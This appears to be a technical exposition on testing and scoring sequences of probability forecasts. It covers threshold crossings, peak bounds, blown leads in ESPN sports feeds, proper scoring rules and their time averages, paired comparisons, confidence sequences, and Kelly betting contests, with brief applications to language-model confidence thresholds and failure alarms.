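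Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026) ran a larger check in *Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts*, which they later expanded into *The Blown Lead Paradox*. The expanded version covers seven seasons and follows both teams in each game, so one game can supply two crossings. It counts a crossing only if time remained on the clock.

| Sport | Level | Crossings | Losses implied by the forecasts | Actual losses | Difference in points (95% interval) |
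|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 0.90 | 9,371 | 8.8% | 12.5% | 3.7 (2.7 to 4.7) |
| Basketball | 0.95 | 8,663 | 4.2% | 6.5% | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |
| Basketball | 0.99 | 7,660 | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.5 (0.1 to 0.9) |
| American football | 0.90 | 1,974 | 7.6% | 8.5% | 0.9 (−0.9 to 2.8) |
| American football | 0.95 | 1,842 | 3.3% | 4.6% | 1.3 (−0.2 to 2.9) |
| American football | 0.99 | 1,705 | 0.5% | 1.6% | 1.1 (0.2 to 2.2) |

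Basketball teams that reached 95 per cent lost about one and a half times as often as the forecasts implied. Football teams that reached that level lost 4.6 per cent of the time, while the forecasts at those crossings implied 3.3 per cent, though the difference could be chance. Comparing the loss rate with the 5 per cent that the level suggests would miss this difference.

The basketball feed had shown almost no errors at fixed times, possibly because of sample size. A cell of the calibration surface holds about 830 games, so an error of 2.3 points would usually fall within the cell's band. Another possible reason is that a first crossing comes just after the forecast has risen, when any overreaction would be largest.

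### How high a failed forecast should have climbed

Judging peaks requires knowing how often a calibrated forecast climbs to x and the event then fails to happen. Aldous (2013) finds this frequency with a betting argument in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*. Suppose the forecast moves from p₀ to 1 or 0 without jumps. As in the bets on revisions, the current forecast is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A gambler buys the ticket if the price reaches x, which is above p₀.

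Let q be the chance that it does. The gambler then spends qx on average. Every stream that ends at 1 has to pass through x on the way, so the gambler holds a ticket whenever the event happens and collects p₀ on average. The bet is fair, so qx = p₀ and q = p₀/x. Streams that reach x and succeed make up p₀ of this chance, which leaves p₀/x − p₀ for those that reach x and fail. Dividing by the overall chance of failure gives

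P(peak ≥ x | event fails) = (p₀/x − p₀)/(1 − p₀) = [p₀/(1 − p₀)] · [(1 − x)/x].

Among forecasts of events that do not happen, 11 per cent of those that start at 0.5 will have reached 0.9 at some point, as will 44 per cent of those that start at 0.8.

In a game between two teams, either can be the loser. Weighting each team's formula by its chance of losing gives

p₀(1 − x)/x + (1 − p₀)(1 − x)/x = 1/x − 1.

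The starting forecast cancels out, as long as neither team started above x. In a perfectly calibrated feed without jumps, the eventual loser will therefore reach 90 per cent in 11 per cent of games, and 95 per cent in 5.3 per cent of games.

This agrees with the rule for first crossings. In 90 games, 100 teams would reach 90 per cent on average: all 90 winners and 10 of the losers. Those 10 losers are 10 per cent of the teams that reached this level, but they come from 11 per cent of the games.

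The same argument works for any number of contestants. If all start below b and exactly one wins, the expected number who ever reach b is 1/b. Aldous applied this to the race for the 2012 Republican presidential nomination, in which commentators thought unusually many candidates had risen and fallen. On the prediction market Intrade, five candidates reached 20 per cent, which is the expected number, and nine reached 16.6 per cent, where six were expected. Aldous and Shkolnikov (2012), in *Fluctuations of Martingales and Winning Probabilities of Game Contestants*, show that the standard deviation of this number can be as large as √(1 − b)/b when every candidate starts with a small chance. For the 16.6 per cent threshold that is about 5.5, so nine candidates is not unusual.

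### Why jumps lower the figure

Real forecasts move in steps, which makes high peaks before a failure rarer. For the coin question with x = 0.75, the formula gives 1/3. The table shows the actual results.

| When the forecast first reaches 0.75 | Chance | Forecast at that moment | Chance of reaching it and then failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the second toss | 1/4 | 0.875 | 1/32 |
| After the third toss | 1/4 | 0.75 | 2/32 |
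| After the last toss | 3/32 | 1 | 0 |
| Never | 13/32 | – | – |

Half of all runs fail, so the true figure is (3/32)/(1/2) = 3/16. Two effects account for the difference. First, a forecast that jumps past 0.75 to 0.875 goes on to fail less often than one that stops at 0.75. This *overshoot* lowers the figure by the average amount by which forecasts pass x before the outcome, counting zero for runs that do not cross, divided by x(1 − p₀):

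(0.25 × 0.125) / (0.75 × 0.5) = 0.0833.

Second, some runs are tied until the last toss and then jump from 0.5 straight to 1. They pass 0.75 only by succeeding, so they never get a chance to reach it and fail. This lowers the figure by (1 − x) times the chance of such a run, again divided by x(1 − p₀):

(0.25 × 0.09375) / (0.75 × 0.5) = 0.0625.

Subtracting both from 1/3 gives 0.1875, or 3/16. The first version of Pipping-Gamón and Wyner's paper, dated February 2026, has different corrections, which would make the probability in this example negative. The formulas here follow the later version.

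Neither correction can be negative, so for forecasts that move in steps the formula gives an upper limit. Too many high peaks are therefore evidence of a fault, but too few may just reflect the jumps. *Information on trajectories* (2026) proves a related result, that a martingale that starts at 1 and eventually vanishes cannot attain the corresponding limit at every level if it moves in separate steps. Recording forecasts less often also hides some peaks, which makes the test less likely to indicate a fault.

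### Blown leads in football and basketball

Pipping-Gamón and Wyner used this limit to test ESPN's forecasts for 1,848 NFL (American football) games and 8,276 NBA (basketball) games. They converted each losing team's peak, m, into a score between 0 and 1. The score is 2 − 1/m if m is at least as high as the favourite's starting probability, f, and 1 − (1 − f)/m if m is lower. With a calibrated feed that never jumps, the scores would be spread evenly, so 5 per cent of games would score 0.95 or more.

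| Score | Expected share at most | Basketball | American football |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 10% | 12.7% | 8.5% |
| 0.95 or more | 5% | 6.3% | 4.5% |
| 0.99 or more | 1% | 1.1% | 1.5% |

The overall test measures the largest excess at any score. Its p-value comes from resampling teams, because games that share a team may be linked. For football the largest excess was 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.736), so the test detected no fault. For basketball it was 9.7 points (p < 0.001). An excess that large must lie below a score of 0.90, because only 12.7 per cent of games scored higher. Much of the fault therefore involves losing teams whose peaks were too ordinary to attract attention.

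Errors in the feed do not explain the basketball result. In 16 games, ESPN at some point gave the eventual loser a probability of exactly 1, but leaving these games out lowered the largest excess only to 9.6 points. It stayed between 9.3 and 10.2 points when any one season was left out. Jumps cannot explain the result either, because they make high peaks rarer. The feed's probabilities may move too much after events in the game, or they may leave out relevant information. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

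A single collapse is very weak evidence that a feed is miscalibrated. When the Chicago Bulls lost to the Los Angeles Lakers in 2019, their score was 0.968, which corresponds to a peak win probability of about 0.97. A calibrated feed could give the loser a peak at least that high in up to 3.2 per cent of games, or up to about 40 games in a full season.

### Models that act at a threshold

Some language models stop and answer once their confidence passes a threshold, and some monitors raise an alarm when a task seems likely to fail. Both act the first time the forecast crosses the threshold, so that is the forecast to check. The tester should fix the threshold in advance and let each run continue after the crossing, so that its outcome becomes known. If the forecasts are calibrated, their average at the first crossing should match how often the event happened in those runs. Resampling whole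 runs gives an uncertainty interval for this comparison.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports how such a rule would have performed on completed reasoning by five models on five benchmarks. At the first step where confidence in a trial answer exceeded 0.95, the answer was wrong 44 per cent of the time on average, compared with less than 5 per cent if confidence had been calibrated. The trial answer can change from step to step, so these confidences do not form a forecast stream. The argument for first crossings still applies, because it requires only that each confidence equal the probability that the current answer is correct, given the information available to the model. Confidence here was the average probability of the words in the answer, which need not match the answer's chance of being correct.

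The tester also has to use different questions from those used to choose the threshold. *LEV* (2026) studied models that can repeat their computation several times before answering. One model answered after a single pass if its confidence had reached the threshold. These answers were 94.8 per cent correct on the data used to set the threshold but only 78.9 per cent correct on new data, although the model's confidence was almost the same.

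Random scatter in a model's forecasts also distorts a test based on crossing a threshold. Suppose the right probability is 0.9 and the model's forecast is randomly either 0.85 or 0.95 at each of ten steps. Nearly every run will reach 0.95, but the event will still happen only 90 per cent of the time. To check for faults other than scatter, the tester can split the samples as in the tests of revisions, using one group to detect the crossing and the other to supply the forecast.

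An operator who stops runs that seem doomed also needs to know how many good runs the alarm will stop. The peak formula gives a limit, with failure as the event and p₀ as its average starting probability, provided every run starts below the threshold. If 30 per cent of runs fail, a calibrated alarm at 0.9 will stop at most 4.8 per cent of the runs that would have succeeded. If 70 per cent fail, the limit rises to 26 per cent, and keeping it below 10 per cent would require a threshold of about 0.96.

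In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) control this share without relying on calibrated forecasts. They read a model's internal activity in each early round of a task and set a cut-off for each round so that a chosen share of successful runs, such as 90 per cent, passes every cut-off. Setting each cut-off separately to keep 90 per cent of successful runs could lose much more than 10 per cent of them overall, because a run has to pass them all.

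Other evaluations of alarms measure usefulness rather than calibration. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, had language models state the chance of failure at every turn and judged the resulting alarms by their accuracy and how early they came. If a monitor gives 0.6 whenever it should give 0.9, an alarm set at 0.6 will go off at the same moments as a calibrated monitor's alarm set at 0.9, and will score just as well. *BAGEN* (2026) stopped runs when the model labelled the task impossible. This saved 28 to 64 per cent of the text that models would have generated on failed runs, and lowered their success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models gave no probability with the label, so these figures cannot show whether they were calibrated.

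For questions about the news, the peak check can be a simple count. Among unrelated questions that start below x, the number that reach x and still resolve no should average at most (1 − x)/x times the sum of the starting forecasts. For 200 questions that start at 0.3 on average, that limit is 3.2 questions when x = 0.95. A calibrated forecaster would have less than a 2 per cent chance of eight or more. The count relies on the starting forecasts, so an excess may mean that they were too low, even if every later revision was sound. The gap at first crossings doesn't depend on the starting forecasts, so it helps to distinguish low starting forecasts from faulty revisions.

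## Scoring a sequence of forecasts and comparing forecasters

ESPN's basketball forecasts passed a calibration check, but so did a forecast that gave every home team a 0.593 chance of winning. A proper score distinguishes the two because it also depends on how well the forecasts separate home wins from home losses.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is proper. It is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not, and lower is again better. The two scores differ most on near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. If an event does not happen, raising its forecast from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the Brier score only from 0.980 to 0.998, but raises the logarithmic score from 4.6 to 6.9.

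Some analysts cap the logarithmic penalty because it has no upper limit. Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, point out that the capped score is no longer proper. If the cap treats any probability below 0.01 as 0.01, a forecaster who believes the chance is 0.005 does better by stating 0. Moving every forecast into the range from 0.01 to 0.99 before scoring removes this advantage, because 0 and 0.005 are then both scored as 0.01.

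In 1973 Allan Murphy split the average Brier score into three parts. Suppose a forecaster uses a limited set of values pₖ. Let nₖ be the number of forecasts at each value, fₖ the frequency of the event among them, and ȳ the overall frequency. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty, where

reliability = Σ(nₖ/n)(pₖ − fₖ)²

resolution = Σ(nₖ/n)(fₖ − ȳ)²

uncertainty = ȳ(1 − ȳ).

Reliability measures miscalibration, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the event's overall frequency.

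The coin question shows how the parts change over time. The excitable forecaster in the third row says 0.9 after a head and 0.1 after a tail.

| Forecaster and moment | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, before the first toss | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Exact, after one toss | 0 | 0.035 | 0.25 | 0.215 |
| Excitable, after one toss | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.25 | 0.260 |
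| Exact, after four tosses | 0 | 0.156 | 0.25 | 0.094 |

After one toss, the excitable forecaster has the same resolution as the exact one, so recalibration would remove the whole difference between their scores. Recalibration could not help a forecaster with low resolution, who needs better information.

Murphy's reliability squares the gaps, while the expected calibration error (ECE) uses their absolute values, though Yang and colleagues equate the two measures. For the excitable forecaster, the ECE is 0.21 and the reliability is 0.045.

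The three parts should be calculated separately at each clock time. The forecaster in the two-week example, whose forecasts were too low in the first week and too high in the second, has a Brier score of 0.21, a reliability of 0.013 and a resolution of 0.053 in each week. Pooling the weeks gives a reliability of 0 and a resolution of 0.04, which hides the miscalibration and understates how much the forecaster knew.

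The uncertainty can also change as questions resolve. In Lin and colleagues' document look-up runs, 66 per cent of all runs succeeded, but only 13 per cent of those that reached the sixth step did. A forecaster who gave exactly those frequencies as probabilities would score 0.225 at the first step and 0.116 at the sixth. A score may therefore improve over time simply because the remaining cases are easier to predict.

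With few questions, chance inflates both reliability and resolution. A calibrated forecaster who spreads 200 forecasts evenly over ten values will show a reliability of about 0.008.

### Language models' scores by lead time

Yang and colleagues measured how language models' scores change as an event approaches. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, collects forecasts from every model on a fixed schedule, with each new forecast halfway between the previous one and the event's close. If the models first forecast an event eight days before it closes, they forecast it again at four days, two days, one day and so on, down to a minimum gap.

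Brier scores for both the models and the market prices on Kalshi generally improved as the close approached. Several of the strongest models beat the market when the event was far off, but the market was the most accurate in the final hours. The researchers attribute this to traders taking in breaking news faster. They left forecasts from the last three hours out of their main results because those forecasts depend mostly on access to live information.

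They also warn against comparing raw scores across lead times, since the same event may be hard to predict a week ahead and almost settled an hour before the end. The set of events also changes with lead time, because only long-running events have forecasts at long lead times. Comparing each model with the market on the same events at the same moment avoids both problems. However, the models had seen the market price, so a small advantage over the market does not show that they could have forecast as well without it.

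| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 ± 0.006 | 0.042 |
| Market price | 0.187 ± 0.006 | 0.069 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 ± 0.006 | 0.041 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 ± 0.008 | 0.060 |

These models are from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The market had a worse ECE than Claude but a slightly better Brier score, which suggests its prices had more resolution. The paper compares the Brier scores with 0.25, the score for always forecasting 0.5, but this is often too easy a standard. If an event has ten possible winners, each with its own yes-or-no market, forecasting 0.1 for all of them scores 0.09.

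### When an average over time stays proper

To get one number for a whole stream, analysts usually average its scores over time. The average rewards honest forecasts if each forecast's weight depends only on what was known when the forecaster made it, and not on the forecast itself. If the weight wₜ depends on later events, the forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by stating

pₜ = E[wₜY | Iₜ] / E[wₜ | Iₜ]

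instead of P(Y = 1 | Iₜ).

The two-day deadline example shows how large the difference can be. The correct forecast is 0.75 on Monday and, if nothing has happened by then, 0.5 on Tuesday. Suppose an analyst adds up a question's daily scores and divides by the number of days it was open. Monday's forecast then has a weight of 1 if the event happens on Monday and ½ if the question stays open. The outcomes in which the event happens have a total weight of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × ½ = 0.625, and the outcome in which it never happens has a weight of 0.25 × ½ = 0.125. The best forecast on Monday is

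0.625 / (0.625 + 0.125) = 0.833.

Under this rule, an honest forecaster has an expected score of 0.172, and one who says 0.833 on Monday has an expected score of 0.167. Dividing by the question's planned life of two days removes the incentive to misreport, because Monday's forecast then always has the same weight. A question that resolves on Monday adds nothing to the total for Tuesday.

The distortion can be much larger when a language model works on a task. In Lin and colleagues' household games, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 31.7 per cent of its runs, and failed runs contained almost four times as many forecasts as successful ones. If an analyst averaged the scores within each run, a model with no other information would score best by opening with a forecast of about 0.64, twice the true chance of success. A model trained on this average would therefore learn to overstate its chance of success.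 The calculation ignores differences in length among successful runs and among failed ones.

### Standing forecasts and late entry

On many forecasting platforms, a forecast stands until the forecaster changes it. This makes it harder to find a fair scoring rule, because some people revise every day and others never do. The table gives the best Monday forecast in the two-day example for both kinds of forecaster.

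| Scoring rule | Forecaster will revise on Tuesday | Forecaster will not return |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the days the question was open | 0.833 | 0.75 |
| Total over those days, divided by the planned life | 0.75 | 0.667 |
| Last forecast before resolution | 1 | 0.75 |
| Monday's forecast only | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Dividing by the planned life is right for a forecaster who revises every day. A forecaster who cannot return to revise must choose one number for both days. Because that number counts on Tuesday only if the event has not yet happened, this forecaster can expect a better score by stating less than 0.75. No average of the two days in the table suits both forecasters. Scoring only one checkpoint, fixed in advance, suits both but ignores the other forecasts. A researcher testing a language model can avoid the conflict by requiring a new forecast at every checkpoint and dividing by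 the planned number of checkpoints.

Forecasters who join late have an advantage because less uncertainty remains. In the coin example, an exact forecaster who forecasts before every toss averages 0.176, while one who joins for the last two tosses averages 0.117 with no more skill. Subtracting a reference forecaster's score at the same checkpoint corrects for this. The reference could be the crowd's median forecast. Checkpoints that a forecaster missed count as a difference of zero. If the reference is also exact, both forecasters in the coin example get zero. The problem does not arise on Prophet Arena because every model answers at the same scheduled times.

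Weather forecasters often report a skill score, which is the percentage by which a forecaster's average score improves on that of a reference forecaster who always states the historical frequency. Lai and colleagues note that this score is not proper. It again divides by a quantity that depends on the outcome. On a single day, if the historical frequency and the true chance of rain are both 0.3, the forecast with the best expected skill score is 0.07. With many days the distortion is small, because one outcome hardly changes the average in the divisor. Subtracting the reference score instead of dividing by it keeps the score proper for any number of days.

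### Comparing two forecasters on the same questions

GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market scored 0.187, each with an interval of ±0.006. These intervals cannot show whether the difference is due to chance, because both forecasters faced the same events and chance affected their scores in largely the same way. It is better to take both forecasts on each question at the same moment, calculate the difference between their scores, and analyse those differences.

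Suppose each event has a 0.7 chance of happening, and forecaster A says 0.7 while forecaster B says 0.6. A's expected Brier score is 0.01 better than B's. An 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference requires about 660 questions if both forecasters answer the same ones, or about 3,300 each if they answer different ones.

Lai and colleagues derived an interval for the average difference. For the Brier score, the difference on question i is

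(pᴬᵢ − Yᵢ)² − (pᴮᵢ − Yᵢ)² = (pᴬᵢ − pᴮᵢ)(pᴬᵢ + pᴮᵢ − 2Yᵢ).

Only Yᵢ is random once the forecasts are known. If πᵢ is the true chance of the event, the variance of this difference is 4(pᴬᵢ − pᴮᵢ)²πᵢ(1 − πᵢ). Nobody knows πᵢ, but πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) is never more than ¼. This gives a cautious 95 per cent interval for n questions:

average difference ± 1.96 √(Σ(pᴬᵢ − pᴮᵢ)²) / n.

The interval is for the average of (πᵢ − pᴬᵢ)² − (πᵢ − pᴮᵢ)², so it shows which forecaster was closer to the true chances. The questions need not have equal chances or come from a stable process, but there must be many of them, and the two forecasters' probabilities must not be nearly identical.

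Lai and colleagues used it on rain forecasts for Queens, New York, from June 2007 to March 2009. The Brier score was 0.125 for forecasts made one day ahead and 0.210 for those made seven days ahead. Each extra day of lead time worsened the score by 0.007 to 0.021, and four of the six increases were statistically significant.

### Testing the whole curve at once

For continuously revised forecasts, Yeh and colleagues calculate this difference and its interval at every clock time and plot them as a curve. They subtract B's Brier score from A's, and lower scores are better, so a positive value favours B. They mistakenly say the opposite under the formula in their preprint.

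A forecaster may be slightly better throughout a game without a significant difference at any one time. Conversely, one significant moment may be a coincidence. Yeh and colleagues therefore test the hypothesis that the two forecasters have equal expected scores at every moment:

1. Square the average difference at each time, average the squares over the game, and multiply by the number of games.
2. For every pair of times s and t, multiply pᴬ − pᴮ at s by pᴬ − pᴮ at t and average the product over the games. The eigenvalues of the resulting table give the sizes of the separate patterns of chance variation in the curve.
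3. Draw a random number from a standard normal distribution for each of the ten largest eigenvalues. Square the numbers, multiply each by its eigenvalue and add them up. Repeat this many times.
4. The p-value is the share of these totals that are at least as large as the result of step 1.

Repeating an unchanged forecast at more checkpoints does not lower the test's p-value. If A's forecast is always 0.1 higher than B's and neither changes during the game, the table has a single non-zero eigenvalue, 0.01, and the p-value is the same as for one checkpoint. Because the differences are squared, a small p-value does not show which forecaster was better or whether the advantage switched from one to the other, so one has to look at the curve as well.

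When Yeh and colleagues simulated games with two equally good forecasters, a test with a nominal 5 per cent error rate wrongly found a difference between 2.8 and 4.6 per cent of the time. They also compared the correct model, which used the score and the strength of the teams, with one that used only the score. The test detected the difference in 38 per cent of simulations with 100 games, 75 per cent with 250 and 98 per cent with 500.

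On the 1,213 real games, ESPN's forecasts were significantly better than four simple models, including one that used only the score and one that used only the teams' strength before the game. They were not significantly better than a logistic regression that combined the two, which had a slightly better Brier score until the last moments of the game. The regression's measure of team strength was ESPN's own forecast before the game, so the result suggests that the information ESPN used during the game, other than the score, added little. It provides little evidence about the quality of ESPN's opening forecasts.

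### Comparing forecasters while results arrive

Lai and colleagues' interval has its stated coverage only at a sample size chosen in advance. Choe and Ramdas construct a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals with a 95 per cent probability that every one contains the true average difference at its time, so an analyst can check it after every outcome and stop at any time. The method uses the same kind of betting argument as e-values, and the width of the intervals adapts to how much the score differences have varied.

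The drawback is a wider interval. The formula for the simplest version gives an interval about 1.55 times as wide as an ordinary one at the sample size the analyst tunes it for, and the ratio is larger at other sizes.

Choe and Ramdas compared forecasts for 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, using one forecast made before each game. FiveThirtyEight's Brier score was worse than that of the Las Vegas betting odds by between 0.0006 and 0.0027. A constant forecast of 0.5 was worse than the odds by between 0.0071 and 0.0112. Single baseball games are so hard to predict that the odds, the best available forecasts, improved on the constant forecast by only about 0.009. FiveThirtyEight's shortfall against the odds was a little under a fifth of that.

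The method tests which forecaster was better on average. Some earlier sequential tests instead check whether one forecaster was ever better than the other. If forecaster A is much worse than forecaster B from Monday to Saturday but slightly better on Sundays, such a test will eventually produce evidence in A's favour, although almost everyone should prefer B.

The confidence sequence requires each outcome to arrive before the next forecast. If forecasts overlap, the analyst has to split the record into interleaved sequences, as in the sequential tests of calibration. Combining these sequences raises the same problem with early stopping, as *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) explains. Choe and Ramdas give valid but more conservative tests for this case, and say that finding a tight confidence sequence for it is an open problem.

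The rain forecasts from Queens also overlapped, but Lai and colleagues' interval compares each forecast with the chance of rain given everything known just before the day in question. Choe and Ramdas instead want to judge a forecast by what was known when the forecaster made it. Their approach therefore has to allow for chance changes in the weather between the forecast and that day, which overlapping forecasts share.

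News questions that are all open at once overlap almost completely, so splitting them into sequences leaves very little data in each sequence. It is better to wait until the planned end of the evaluation, then average each question's paired differences over its checkpoints, using fixed weights, and resample whole groups of linked questions to get an interval.

### When the order of the forecasts matters

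An average score doesn't depend on the order of the forecasts. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) gives the example of two forecasters, Bob and Alice, who estimate the chance of a home win at the start of each quarter of a basketball game that the home team wins. Bob's forecasts are 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, and Alice's are 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8. Both have an average Brier score of 0.145, although Bob drops from 0.8 to 0.5 and returns to 0.8 a quarter after Alice reaches it.

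Beuoy makes the two bet against each other. They start with equal shares of the money and follow the *Kelly criterion*, which sets the size of a bet to maximise the expected logarithm of the bettor's wealth. At each quarter, the procedure is as follows:

1. Value each forecaster's holdings, V, at the current price m of a ticket that pays 1 if the home team wins.
2. Set the price so that every bet has a taker. This price is the average of the forecasts, weighted by V. Since V depends on m, one has to solve for both together.
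3. Give a forecaster who states p new holdings worth V·p/m if the home team wins and V(1 − p)/(1 − m) if it loses.
4. Repeat this with the next forecasts, and pay out on the holdings after the game.

| Start of quarter | Bob's forecast | Alice's forecast | Price | Bob's share | Alice's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
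| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

Bob bought tickets at 0.65 and sold them at 0.50, then bet against the home team at 0.66 and had to buy back at 0.80. Alice took the other side each time and finished with 0.59 of the money. The result of the game made no difference, because the two agreed in the last quarter and had closed all their bets. Bob lost because he was slower to reach opinions that both later shared. This contest would not detect even a large error in their final forecast of 0.8.

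Vecer showed earlier, in *Dynamic Probability Scoring Rules, Statistical Martingale Testing and Model Selection*, that when two traders using different evolving forecasts trade against each other in a similar way, the one using the true probabilities has a positive expected profit against any rival.

Beuoy tested the method on simulated games in which the first team to reach 100 points wins if it leads by at least two. Beuoy compared a correct model with a faulty one and counted how often each measure ranked the correct model higher after a single game.

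| Fault in the other model | Betting | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a point set at 0.53 instead of 0.50 | 55.1% | 49.9% |
| Chance of winning a point set at 0.50 instead of 0.53 | 76.3% | 80.5% |
| Too much weight on the last ten points | 96.0% | 80.2% |
| Reacts to an irrelevant variable | 74.4% | 58.3% |

Betting was much better at exposing models whose forecasts moved too much, but worse in one of the two cases with a fixed error. Its advantage grew when the forecasters carried their money over from game to game. After 50 games, betting identified the correct model more often than the average scores did in 61 of 110 combinations of correct and faulty models, equally often in 47 and less often in 2. All these results come from simulations of one simple game, and the faulty models in the 110 combinations differed only in the chance of winning a point.

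A forecaster's result depends partly on the rival's forecasts. Suppose Bob bets against someone who says 0.65 in every quarter. If the home team wins, Bob finishes slightly ahead, with 0.503 of the money, even though the rival has a better average Brier score, 0.1225. Two forecasters who always agree never bet, even if both are badly calibrated.

The final shares also depend on the starting stakes. If Bob starts with 0.75 of the money, he ends with 0.63, still more than Alice, despite losing in both rounds of trading. Comparing each final share with its starting value shows who gained, but the size of the gain also depends on the stakes. Alice's money grows by 19 per cent if she and Bob start with equal shares, but by only 5 per cent if she starts with 0.75.

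The final share is also not a proper score, because a forecaster's own statement moves the price. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 0.9, a rival states 0.5, and they bet once with equal stakes. The forecaster's expected share is 0.595 after stating 0.9, but 0.600 after stating 1. The betting contest is therefore useful for comparing forecasts that people or models made for another purpose. Anyone who wants to pay forecasters, or train a language model, should use a proper score with fixed weights.
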